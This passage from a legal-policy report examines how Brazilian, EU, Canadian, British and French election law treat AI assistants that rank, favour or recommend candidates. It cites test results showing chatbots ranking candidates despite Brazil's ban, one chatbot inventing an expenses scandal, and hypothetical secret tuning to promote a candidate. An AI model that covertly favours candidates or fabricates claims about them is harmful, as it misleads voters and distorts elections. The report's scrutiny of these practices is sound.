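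The ban took effect when it was published in early March, about seven months before the vote. It is part of the court's standing rules, so it should also apply to later elections unless the court changes it.

A Brazilian complainant needs much less evidence than an American one. Suppose Gemini favours an incumbent governor because she gets more press coverage. That is legal under FECA, but the Brazilian ban covers any form of favouring, so Google could be breaking it even if nobody at the company wanted to help her. Google could also be breaking the ban if an executive secretly tuned the assistant or the governor's campaign paid for the answers. In all three cases, the answers alone could be enough to prove a violation, without an internal email or a contract.

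It is less clear how the ban applies to a campaign's own chatbot. Since 2024 the TSE has let campaigns use labelled chatbots to talk to voters, as long as the bot does not simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person. A bot like Dean.Bot, which answered in Dean Phillips's voice, would break that rule. But a campaign bot that follows the rule still exists to promote its candidate, and the 2026 ban contains no exception for it. A judge would probably infer one, and might then have to decide whether it also covered the company supplying the underlying model.

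The court's advertising rules do not apply to private messages that individuals send to willing recipients, so a Brazilian can still tell a friend on WhatsApp whom to vote for. Claude is not allowed to give that friend the same advice. The difference is defensible because an assistant reaches so many voters.

### Weak sanctions

The resolution doesn't set a penalty for breaking the ban. Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the changes as a whole were not meant to threaten and punish those taking part in the election.

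The court could order a daily fine, according to Diogo Rais, an election lawyer quoted by the news agency AFP in The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). But no rule sets the amount in advance, and a company could challenge it in court. A different article of the resolution expressly mentions daily fines, which might help a company argue that the court left them out of the chatbot ban on purpose. Toffoli said in July that politicians who abused AI would lose their seats, but that penalty wouldn't apply to a company like OpenAI.

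The court's other tool is the compliance plan, in which application providers must describe how they will meet their duties, including those under the article that contains the ban, with deadlines and measurable indicators. Boselli and colleagues support the idea but see two gaps. The resolution does not clearly require anyone to publish the plans, so they could become a formality. It also ties them to the registration that a company needs to sell paid promotion of political content, so on their reading a company that does not sell such promotion needs no plan.

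The wording is arguably broader, since it addresses application providers in general, but the only consequence it specifies is losing that registration. Losing it may matter to a company with a large advertising business, but not to Anthropic, which has said Claude will not carry advertisements.

### Seven assistants before and after the ban

The best evidence on whether the assistants changed comes from the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), which tested them repeatedly during 2026. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) describes the first round of tests, in March, before the court published the resolution. The researchers opened a new free account with each of seven assistants and asked every question in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

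They asked who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for and which candidate was best. They also asked which candidate would be best on crime, health and the economy, and who was the best candidate for governor in each of five states. Separate questions covered trust in the voting system.

The researchers then had to decide which answers the ban would forbid. They found the resolution's verbs (rank, recommend, suggest and prioritise) unclear, and no court had yet interpreted them. They treated any ranking of candidates as forbidden, whatever it was based on. This included listing candidates in order of their poll results, even if the assistant said it had no favourite.

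ITS Rio repeated the test in May, about two months after the ban took effect. The table shows the share of answers that contained a ranking in this second round of *Boca de IA* (2026).

| Assistant | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
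| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average rose after the ban, but only because of Meta AI. Without it, the average fell slightly, from about 77% to 74%. In March, Meta AI blocked election questions altogether. Meta replaced the underlying model in early April, and ITS Rio thinks this may explain the change. It seems more likely that the new model lacked the old block than that Meta decided to defy the court.

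The figures for individual assistants are also imprecise. Each assistant answered only 11 questions about candidates in May, so one answer changes its score by nine percentage points. Claude's rise from 17% to 55% amounts to about four more answers with a ranking, and DeepSeek's fall amounts to about four fewer. Changes this small could be partly chance. The safest conclusion is that the ban had no large, general effect in its first two months.

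Some of the May answers came close to recommendations. When asked about crime, Grok gave a "practical recommendation" that singled out Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor, for his record of reducing violence. Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest candidate for governor of São Paulo, citing polls and a betting market that gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. Brazil had banned betting contracts on elections the month before. ITS Rio also pointed out that the researchers had asked who was the best candidate, not who was most likely to win.

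Other answers were much more cautious. When asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude said it would be inappropriate to name one and that voters should decide by their own values. It then summarised the polls, starting with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was leading, and suggested comparing the candidates' proposals. Under ITS Rio's definition, this answer also seems to count as ranking.

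Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports that in the fourth round, in July, which covered the presidential race and the contests for governor in all 27 states, chatbots ranked candidates in 90% of cases. The results are hard to compare directly with May's because this round covered a wider range of contests, but there was still no sign of general compliance.

### Other tests before the vote

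In April, AFP found clearer breaches than a list of poll results when it asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates for the 2026 elections would be. All three ranked politicians. ChatGPT said the "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, although Tarcísio had ruled out running for president. Lula came between second and fifth. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival and son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, came last or did not appear.

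OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and continues to refine its models. Google said that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. That is a poor defence under the ban, which applies even when a user asks for a ranking and regardless of the company's opinion.

A transcript dated 12 March and published by the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos (2026) shows a chatbot ranking likely presidential candidates from least to most corrupt, with Zema first. A court could easily call this a ranking, and it could damage a candidate more than a list of poll results would.

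Two larger studies appeared shortly before the vote. In September, *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported on an analysis of 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The analysis found that the tools suggested candidates and could influence voters' decisions.

On 2 October, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported milder findings from a study by FGV, a Brazilian university and research institution. The assistants avoided recommending a vote, but they named Lula first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the incumbent and led many first-round polls, which may be enough to explain the order.

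These results conflict less than they seem to, because an assistant can refuse to say whom to vote for and still list the candidates in order of popularity. Such a list breaks the ban under ITS Rio's definition, but not under a narrower one that counts only a stated preference. The companies can therefore cite the refusals as evidence that they comply, while their critics can cite the lists as evidence that they don't.

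### What the court and prosecutors did

The TSE seems to have put more effort into guidance than punishment. On 3 August it signed an agreement with the federal attorney general's office on good practice for AI in the elections (TSE, 2026). The agreement was to produce a guide for public bodies, parties, candidates and digital platforms, according to O Dia's *Tribunal Eleitoral e AGU vão lançar guia para uso de IA* (2026).

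In September the court launched its own AI tool to answer questions about voting procedures and election rules (iG's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026)). The tool gives voters a safer source for practical questions, such as how to justify not voting, but it does not replace an assistant that helps them choose a candidate.

Federal prosecutors added ITS Rio's May report on the tests to the file of one of their own proceedings. Alves (2026), in *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*, attributes the later finding that 90% of the analyzed responses broke the rule to joint research by ITS Rio and the prosecutors. It isn't clear whether the proceeding led to action against any company, or whether the court has enforced the ban since the election.

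Days before the vote, electoral courts were still working out how to apply the wider AI rules. *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) describes a project that found both new interpretations of the rules and difficulties in applying them.

Brazil's lack of visible enforcement has different causes from the FEC's paralysis. The TSE had all its members, and outsiders had given it evidence that did not depend on a company's internal documents, but it lacked a settled penalty and a clear definition. It may also have hesitated to start a legal fight with several of the world's largest technology companies during a presidential campaign, although nobody at the court has said so.

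Prosecutors may at least have good evidence if they act later. ITS Rio collects chatbots' answers about the presidential race and all 27 contests for governor every day, and researchers, journalists and public institutions can ask for access, according to its *Boca de IA* website. A court could then examine an answer long after the company had replaced the model that wrote it. But ITS Rio collects the answers through the companies' programming interfaces, which may not give exactly the same answers as the apps voters use.

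### Is a list of poll results a recommendation?

The ban is hard to apply because it covers not only explicit endorsements such as "vote for Lula" but also suggesting or prioritising candidates and favouring them indirectly. Almost any useful answer about an election could do one of these. For example, if a voter asks who is leading the polls, an accurate answer has to rank the candidates. On ITS Rio's reading, that answer would break the ban even if newspapers had already published the same ranking.

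That reading seems too broad for a legal rule, although it makes sense for researchers who want to measure answers consistently. A court could reasonably distinguish between reporting a ranking the user asked for and using poll results to answer a different question. If someone asks who would be best for the health service, an assistant that replies with the poll leaders is treating popularity as a sign of merit. ITS Rio found that candidates with low poll numbers, such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta, rarely appeared at all, which may harm them more than a low ranking would.

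An assistant could list every registered candidate in random order and link to each one's official programme, which would remove the advantage of always coming first. But it would still have to choose how much to write about each candidate and which policies to mention. Because the ban covers "indirect" favouring, an opponent could challenge any of those choices.

The ban also forbids advice that doesn't steer voters. Claude's recommendation of Karen Bass to Mia Taylor would be illegal in Brazil, even if Claude gave equally good advice to conservatives. It would probably also be illegal for a chatbot to tell a voter that she agreed with one candidate on seven issues out of ten, as voting-advice websites in the Netherlands have long done.

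Voters probably lose little from the ban in a presidential race, because most already know something about Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. They lose more in the elections for Congress, where a voter in a big state chooses one federal deputy from hundreds of candidates. Without an assistant's help, a voter may rely on a familiar surname or a relative's suggestion, and neither is obviously a better guide.

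Companies can comply most safely by making their assistants less useful. In March, Meta AI was the only one of the seven that never ranked candidates. When ITS Rio asked it who was running for president, it replied that it could not find specific information about that year's candidates. If the court started imposing heavy fines without first defining a recommendation, other companies would have reason to copy Meta.

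A narrower ban would avoid much of this. The court could forbid an assistant from stating its own preference or consistently favouring a candidate across many conversations, but let it report polls and compare a voter's stated views with the candidates' programmes. Nascimento (2026) argues in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that the existing rule lacks public tests of whether chatbots obey it. A narrower rule would need such tests even more, because regulators would have to check for skew across thousands of answers instead of looking for a forbidden sentence in one.

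## How do European Union rules treat a chatbot that gives voting advice?

The European Union (EU) has no equivalent of Brazil's ban, so an AI assistant there may recommend a candidate when a voter asks. An unpaid recommendation is probably not political advertising under EU law. But from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, including unintended ones. The EU's AI Act also sets strict requirements for AI systems intended to influence votes, so they don't apply to most general-purpose assistants.

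### What counts as political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) took full effect on 10 October 2025. It defines two kinds of message as political advertising. The first is a message from a political actor, such as a party, candidate or minister, or one that others produce or spread on the actor's behalf, unless it is purely private or commercial. The second is a message from anyone else that is "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or lawmaking.

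Either kind of message must also be "normally provided for remuneration", produced in-house, or part of an advertising campaign under a contract. If a campaign pays a publisher, in money or in kind, the publisher must label the advertisement, name the sponsor, and publish a notice that includes the amount paid and whether the money came from inside the EU. In the three months before an election, the publisher may not sell advertising about that election to sponsors from outside the EU, except permanent residents who can vote in it.

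In-house work is work an organisation does for itself with its own resources, as when a party's staff write its social media posts. Calabrese (2026) explains in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* that the only rules that apply to such work are those on using personal data to decide who sees a political advertisement online.

### Is an unpaid answer covered?

Suppose Smith is now standing for the Irish parliament, and ChatGPT favours her because Irish newspapers write more about her than about her rivals. This skew isn't political advertising, because Smith did not ask for the answers and nobody designed them to help her. Under the regulation's preamble, design must be evident from factors such as a message's content, sponsor and timing, and the message's impact is not enough by itself. Test results like the Dutch authority's therefore could not alone make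 an assistant's answers advertising.

If OpenAI deliberately tuned ChatGPT to recommend Smith, the answers would be designed to influence the election. But OpenAI would be acting on its own behalf with its own engineers, which looks like in-house work. If so, OpenAI would have no duty under this regulation to label the answers or tell voters what it had done. In a US race, it might at least have to report the cost of telling people to vote for her.

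The hardest case is when Smith's campaign asks for favourable answers and gives nothing in return. OpenAI would struggle to call the work in-house because it would be acting for a political actor, and whether the labelling rules applied would depend largely on the words "normally provided for remuneration". When the European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted on draft guidance in 2025, the civil-liberties group Liberties pointed out that the phrase could describe services that people generally pay for, or only those that somebody actually paid for. The draft's examples seemed to reflect the second meaning, under which the rules would not cover a free favour. Under the first, the rules could cover it once OpenAI was selling similar mentions to other customers.

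OpenAI would have another defence, because the regulation exempts online intermediary services that receive nothing for the specific message. The exemption is mainly for social networks that host users' posts, but ChatGPT could qualify because the Commission now classifies it as a search engine, and EU law defines search engines as intermediary services. The obvious objection is that ChatGPT writes its own answers rather than carrying other people's words as a social network does.

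A free favour is therefore the arrangement most likely to count as an illegal contribution under US law and the most likely to fall outside this EU regulation. But the regulation leaves campaign finance to the member states, so a national ban on corporate donations could still apply.

The rules fit much better if Smith's campaign pays. The preamble lists sponsored search results and promotion in rankings as forms of political advertising, and a paid mention in a chatbot's answer resembles both. OpenAI would have to keep records of the deal for seven years. If a national authority asked for them in the last month before the election, OpenAI would have 48 hours to hand them over. Journalists and rival candidates could also request them, which Jones, Smith's opponent in the American examples, could not do.

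The closest EU counterpart to the US press exemption covers political opinions and other content under editorial responsibility, unless a third party pays for it. A consultation draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) gives opinion columns and broadcast interviews as examples. As under the US exemption, a newspaper's chatbot has a stronger claim to this exemption than ChatGPT, because OpenAI could hardly claim editorial responsibility for ChatGPT's answers while also arguing that it is only an intermediary.

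### A party's own chatbot

A chatbot that a party runs to win votes is political advertising because the party is behind it. But if the party puts the bot on its own website and pays no publisher, the regulation doesn't require a label. Under the draft guidance, a party's unpaid social media post likewise needs no label, even if a public-relations firm helped prepare it, though the firm would still have to keep records.

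The company that supplies the underlying model might be exempt as a provider of "ancillary" services, which have no direct influence on an advertisement's content. That description fits a web host better than a language model that generates the bot's words. But under the draft guidance, suppliers that don't know they are involved in political advertising are typically ancillary, so a company selling general access to its model would probably be exempt.

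The rules on personal data could restrict the party more. Suppose its bot stores the fact that a voter is left-wing and worried about rent, and uses this to choose which advertisement to show her. The party may target her like this only with data it collected from her, and only if she has explicitly agreed to that data being used for political advertising. Even with her consent, it may not profile her using sensitive data such as her political opinions.

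These rules also apply to in-house work, so they could cover some deliberate tuning. If OpenAI promoted Smith only to users whose past conversations suggested that they were undecided, it would need their explicit consent. It is less clear whether an assistant is targeting a user when it responds to what she just said. If that counts as targeting, the rules would make it hard for a political chatbot to hold a conversation.

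### Google and Meta left the market

Google and Meta suspended political advertising across the EU before the regulation took full effect. Calabrese, who wrote her guide for civil-society groups, thinks this created a "significant democratic deficit", because private companies now decide which political messages anyone can pay to promote. Meta's ban covers "social issue" advertisements that may fall outside the EU definition of political advertising. Some groups found they could write "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change". The companies also closed their archives of political advertisements in the EU, which researchers had used to study campaigns.

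When it published its final guidance, the European Commission said in *Commission publishes guidelines to support the implementation of the Regulation* that the regulation does not prohibit any type of communication. That is correct, but it doesn't help a charity whose advertisement Meta has refused. According to the draft guidance, companies that reject political advertising must still ask advertisers to declare whether an advertisement is political. In October 2026 the Commission launched a pilot of a public archive, described in its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, but the archive can only contain advertisements that companies still accept. Erikson recommends that countries copying the EU's rules work with platforms to clarify how to apply them.

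One benefit of the withdrawal may have been to reduce the advertising advantage of Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, and its allies. According to a later Liberties report, they had dominated digital political spending in the country. A ban on paid political advertising affects the biggest spenders most, although they can move the money elsewhere.

OpenAI could make the same choice as Google and Meta. In the summer of 2026 it announced that it would sell advertising space in ChatGPT across Europe. If it still keeps advertisements away from politics, Smith's campaign won't be able to buy a labelled mention. The campaign could still rewrite its web pages so that ChatGPT picks up its arguments, and the answer would carry no label showing voters why it had changed.

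### Which assistants must assess election risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) matters more for unpaid answers. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on elections. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

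On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was "like a search engine", and that the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). The law can apply to such an assistant through the service that contains it.

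| Assistant | Position under the DSA |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Designated in August 2026, with duties from January 2027 |
| Copilot in Bing | Covered as part of Bing, a designated search engine |
| AI Overviews | Covered as part of Google Search, also designated |
| Grok within X | Covered as part of X, a designated social network |
| Claude and other standalone assistants | No designation of their own by the end of August 2026 |

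ChatGPT's classification may not cover all of its answers. The 159.1 million people are users of its search function, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the Commission may not have designated the ordinary chat function in its own right, but argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine. Including the chat function seems more sensible for elections. Otherwise, the law might cover an answer about Smith that drew on this morning's news but not one based on ChatGPT's training alone, and a voter might not notice the difference.

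### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission began asking about chatbots and elections well before it designated ChatGPT. In March 2024 it asked Bing, Google Search and six large platforms how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including false answers that could mislead voters. In May it demanded internal documents about Copilot in Bing that Microsoft had left out of its first reply. The Commission's election guidelines that spring also identified the creation and spread of AI-generated content as systemic risks, as Stanusch and colleagues describe.

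Microsoft's apparent block on election questions in Copilot also dates from May 2024, so the Commission's pressure may have contributed, though the timing doesn't prove it. As under Brazil's ban, refusing to discuss elections may be a company's safest way to comply, even if voters would be better off with a good answer.

The Commission does not appear to have made any public demand about an assistant that favoured one candidate over another. OpenAI's first risk assessment under the DSA will be an early indication of whether companies treat such bias as an election risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect these assessments to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, where much unintended bias probably begins.

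### A skew can matter without a motive

A credible business reason was enough to defeat the Gmail complaint under FECA, but it wouldn't end a DSA inquiry into OpenAI, because the DSA concerns risks rather than motives. If tests found that ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a Dutch party to voters who agreed with that party, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had looked for this problem and what it had done about it. Once a regulator has published such results, OpenAI would also find it hard to call the problem unforeseeable.

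The DSA also makes evidence easier to get. The Commission can demand internal documents and explanations of how an algorithm works without first showing that the company probably broke the law. Such a request might reveal that an executive had added "recommend Smith" to the system prompt, or that there was a secret arrangement with Smith's campaign.

Outside researchers who pass a vetting process can also request internal data to study systemic risks, and other qualifying researchers have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the first route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Public data will reveal little about the answers voters get from ChatGPT, because most of its answers are in private conversations.

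The DSA requires companies to manage risks but not to be neutral. OpenAI could openly endorse Smith and argue that the endorsement was lawful political speech, which EU law also protects. The Commission would then have to show that the endorsement created a systemic risk and that OpenAI had done too little to reduce it. "Negative effects" on elections is a vague standard, and a company could reasonably fear that officials would use it against answers they disliked. Civil-liberties groups raise much the same objection to the FTC's proposal in the United States.

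Smith's rivals may also find the DSA too slow. The Commission issued its first fine under it, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after opening the investigation. By then a candidate would have won or lost. These duties normally don't cover a small party's chatbot or a less popular general-purpose assistant, however skewed their answers are, because they have too few users.

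### The AI Act and the word "intended"

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. Its list of high-risk systems includes those "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or referendum, or how people vote. The list excludes tools whose output voters do not directly see, such as software for planning a campaign's leaflet rounds. The maker of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

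Whether a system is intended to influence votes depends on the use its provider specifies in instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool for writing, coding, research and many other tasks, not as a way to win elections. An unintended skew in its answers therefore doesn't make ChatGPT high-risk, even if it affects many voters.

If a company advertised an assistant as a way to persuade people to vote for Smith, the system would be high-risk. If the company tuned it in secret to do the same thing and described it as a neutral helper, it could argue that persuasion was not among the specified uses. A regulator could reply that instructions in the system prompt reveal the real intended use. That reading would be better, since otherwise a company could avoid the rules by hiding what it was doing, but the wording of the rules doesn't guarantee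 it. An arrangement with a campaign raises the same problem, although a contract promising favourable answers would be strong evidence of what the company intended.

A campaign's own chatbot fits the high-risk category best, because its purpose is to win votes and it talks to voters directly. If Smith's party built one on Claude, the party or its contractor would normally take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, because it gave a general-purpose system a new purpose. Anthropic would not become responsible just by supplying the model.

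Voting-advice tools are harder to classify. A tool that tells someone which party suits her is in some sense meant to affect her choice, even if its maker doesn't care which party she picks. Yet the founder of a site like keus.nl, the Dutch voting aid that ran on Claude, could say that it was meant to inform voters, not influence them. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and a clear answer for voting aids would be useful.

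The AI Act applies in part to general-purpose assistants. Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for them lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. That category is aimed at large-scale attempts to distort people's beliefs or behaviour, so a slight preference for an incumbent may not qualify.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of EU amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. For stand-alone systems, including those meant to influence votes, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A party can therefore use a persuasive chatbot in France's presidential election, due in April 2027, without meeting these duties.

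## Do spending rules in Canada, the United Kingdom and France reach an assistant's answers?

Spending rules in Canada, the United Kingdom and France cover a party's own chatbot fairly well, but probably don't cover unintended skew in an AI assistant's answers. It is harder to say whether they cover a company that deliberately tunes its assistant to help a party without the party's knowledge.

All three countries cap campaign spending, and they also regulate outside help because a company could otherwise get around the cap by campaigning for a party itself. The test in Canada is mostly whether someone paid to reach an audience, in the United Kingdom it is the apparent purpose of the help, and in France it is whether the candidate benefits.

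### Canada and the price of placement

Canada's federal rules are in the *Canada Elections Act* (2000), most recently amended in September 2026. Only individuals, not companies or unions, may contribute to parties and candidates. A free favour that an AI company arranged with a party would therefore probably be an illegal contribution, much as it would be under FECA.

The Act regulates two kinds of advertising. *Election advertising* is a message sent to the public during the campaign that promotes or opposes a party or candidate, including by taking a position on an issue associated with them. *Partisan advertising* covers the same kinds of messages in the months before a scheduled election, except those that only discuss an issue. Both kinds must carry a tagline naming whoever authorised them.

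These definitions could cover a great deal of online talk. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, therefore treats an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a *placement cost*, the price of buying space or access to an audience. A paid post by an influencer counts because the party is buying access to the influencer's followers, but an unpaid post by the same person doesn't. Michael Pal, a law professor, defended this caution before a parliamentary committee, saying that the rules shouldn't restrict people's ability "to share information organically" (openparliament.ca).

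A chatbot on a party's own website is usually not advertising, because the party pays nobody for the space, so it needs no tagline. But its cost is still an election expense. Lin quotes Elections Canada's handbook, under which campaigns must report the cost of designing, developing and distributing online communications used during the election, "regardless of whether or not they are election advertising". The cost counts whenever the party paid it. If a party spent $200,000 building a bot in the spring and $2,000 a day running it through a 37-day campaign, $274,000 would count towards its spending limit. Voters would learn of this spending only from the party's financial return after the election, and the bot might never mention who was behind it.

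Canada's public registry of online political advertisements has the same gap. It covers only paid advertising, according to *Elections Canada Releases Guidance on New Digital Registry Requirements* (2019), by the law firm Cassels. Websites and apps must keep a registry only if they sell advertising space, as Blakes' *Canada's New Registry Requirements* (2019) notes, and have enough visitors (three million a month for an English-language service). ChatGPT might have to keep one if it sells advertisements in Canada, but it would list only the advertisements, not its answers. Claude carries no advertisements, so it would have nothing to register.

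An ordinary answer from a general-purpose assistant is not advertising either, because nobody paid to place it. But if OpenAI sold sponsored mentions to other customers and gave one to a party for free, Elections Canada could say that the mention "would normally have" a placement cost and is therefore advertising.

The other category that might apply is *partisan activity*, which covers activities that promote or oppose a party, such as canvassing and rallies. Under the Act, a *third party* is anyone who campaigns but is not a party or candidate. Third parties may spend money on partisan activities within a cap, but they must register and report once they have spent more than a small amount. Lin argues that a persuasive chatbot works more like a canvasser than an advertisement, so this category suits it better.

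The comparison works for an advocacy group's bot, because the group released it to win votes, but not for an unintended skew. If ChatGPT mentions the Liberals first because newspapers write more about them, OpenAI has not carried out any activity to promote the Liberals. An unintended skew therefore fits neither category, even if it reaches many voters.

A company might have more trouble denying responsibility for what its assistant says. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for misleading information its website chatbot gave a customer. But that customer could show his loss, and Lin points out that harm to an election is nearly impossible to measure afterwards.

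### Britain's purpose test

British law calls organisations that campaign around elections without standing candidates *non-party campaigners*. The Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), the government's draft statutory code, explains when their spending counts. For a general election, the rules apply to the 365 days up to and including polling day. If the prime minister calls an early election, the period applies retrospectively, so a campaigner can be in it without knowing.

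Spending in that period counts only if it meets the *purpose test*, which means that people can reasonably regard it as intended to promote the success of a party, or of a group of candidates, by influencing how people vote. The Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance, considers four factors: whether there is a call to action, the tone towards a party, the context and timing, and how a reasonable person would see the activity.

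An assistant that tells undecided voters to choose one party has made a call to action. If it merely describes the party more warmly, tone is the only factor that points toward regulation. Timing also matters, because the Commission is unlikely to treat a long-running campaign as regulated if it continues unchanged, but may do so if someone alters it shortly before the vote.

A commercial motive protects companies much less under the British purpose test than under the FEC's commercial-purpose test, because under the British code it is "immaterial" that an activity also has another purpose. The FEC accepted Google's explanation that it ran Gmail's spam filter to protect its users and its brand, but that explanation alone would not settle the question under the British code.

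Even so, an unintended skew probably does not meet the test. A reasonable person who knew that ChatGPT also writes code and plans meals would not usually conclude that OpenAI built it to elect the Conservatives. Very lopsided answers might raise that suspicion, but so would heavy press coverage of one party.

Under the code, campaign material counts only if the campaigner makes it available to the public or a section of it, and material for people who have signed up to receive it does not count. An AI company could argue that its users have signed up and that each answer goes only to the person who asked. The better reading is that users signed up for an assistant rather than for campaign material, and that the answers are available to the public because anyone can open an account. The code's examples of people who have signed up are members and supporters, which fits this reading, but no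 court seems to have considered a chatbot.

The media exclusion is also narrower than the American press exemption. It covers newspapers, periodicals, the BBC, the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and licensed broadcasters, but doesn't mention websites. To rely on the exclusion, OpenAI would have to argue that ChatGPT is a newspaper or periodical.

If the company has an arrangement with a party, the rules on benefits in kind apply. A service that a party gets free or at a special discount and uses in its campaign counts towards the party's spending limit and is also a donation from the company. Unlike Canada and France, the United Kingdom lets companies donate if they are registered and do business there. A British AI company, unlike an American one, could therefore legally tune its assistant at a party's request if the party reported the value and stayed under its spending limit.

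### Imprints

A *digital imprint* is a notice of who is responsible for online political material and on whose behalf they published it. The Elections Act 2022 requires one on paid political advertisements from anyone, and on unpaid material from parties, candidates, elected politicians and registered non-party campaigners if people can reasonably regard the material as intended to influence an election, even if it doesn't name a candidate.

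A party's chatbot therefore needs an imprint in Britain, even on the party's own website, but in Canada it usually needs no tagline. The same is probably true of a politician's bot when it promotes him for re-election. Lin cites a BBC report from August 2025 about an MP who created an AI version of himself.

Unpaid answers from ChatGPT need no imprint unless OpenAI has registered as a campaigner. Oddly, a company that broke the law by not registering would therefore have no duty to label its unpaid answers.

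### The 2026 elections bill

Parliament is rewriting much of this law. The government introduced the Representation of the People Bill on 12 February 2026 and expects it to be in force before the next general election, due by 15 August 2029, according to SPICe Spotlight's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026). The bill had reached the House of Lords by late November.

It does not appear to include any rule about what AI assistants tell voters. Most of the argument over AI has been about deepfakes, which are fake videos or recordings of real people. In a Lords debate, several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians, but the government refused because it said there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The Conservative MP George Freeman had reported a deepfake video of himself defecting to Reform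 UK, but the police told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime.

MPs have also used the bill to tighten the rules on donations. In September the Commons debated a clause that would treat any gift of cryptocurrency to a party as coming from someone who isn't allowed to give (Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026)). The clause covers each existing type of donation, including property provided for a party's "use or benefit". That type is the closest match for free help from an AI company, but the debate was about cryptocurrency rather than such help.

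Britain bans political advertising on television and radio, and UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* would extend the ban to online video and audio, including smart speakers. If a party paid for a voice assistant to mention it, the amendment would probably forbid the mention. An unpaid recommendation would still be legal because it isn't an advertisement. The Lords had not yet considered the amendment.

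The Electoral Commission's work on AI has similar priorities. Before the May 2026 elections, it launched a pilot to detect deepfake audio and video (Electoral Commission). The Commission regulates money and imprints, not the content of campaign material, as an MP answering on its behalf told the Commons (Parallel Parliament). If ChatGPT told voters something false about a candidate, the Commission would have no obvious power to correct it.

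The think tank Demos has asked the government to close that gap. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, and found factual errors in 34.1% of their answers about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. One chatbot invented an expenses scandal, which could hurt a candidate. But the error rate, like Forum AI's American figures, does not measure steering.

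### France's ban on company help

Article L52-8 of the French Electoral Code bars companies and other organisations, except political parties, from helping to finance a candidate's campaign. They may not give money or provide goods, services or "other direct or indirect advantages" below the usual price, as quoted by France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2016). The article also bars foreign states and companies from giving candidates material help.

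The French term "indirect advantages" is broader than anything in the Canadian or British rules, and it clearly covers a free chatbot. It is harder to determine how much such a chatbot is worth.

Each candidate files a campaign account with France's national campaign finance commission, the CNCCFP. According to the CNCCFP's *Guide à l'usage des candidats aux élections et de leur mandataire* (2025), which covers most elections other than the presidential one, a candidate must enter any permitted benefit in kind as both income and spending, at the most accurate value she can estimate. If the commission thinks her figure is too low, it can substitute its own.

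Suppose Smith is running for the National Assembly with a spending cap of €70,000. She has declared €60,000, and a company has given her a chatbot that it sells to others for €20,000. Counting the chatbot at its market price brings her spending to €80,000, so she would owe the state the €10,000 excess. The gift is also illegal, whatever its value. The commission could reject her account, in which case she would lose the public reimbursement of her expenses and a judge could bar her from standing for office.

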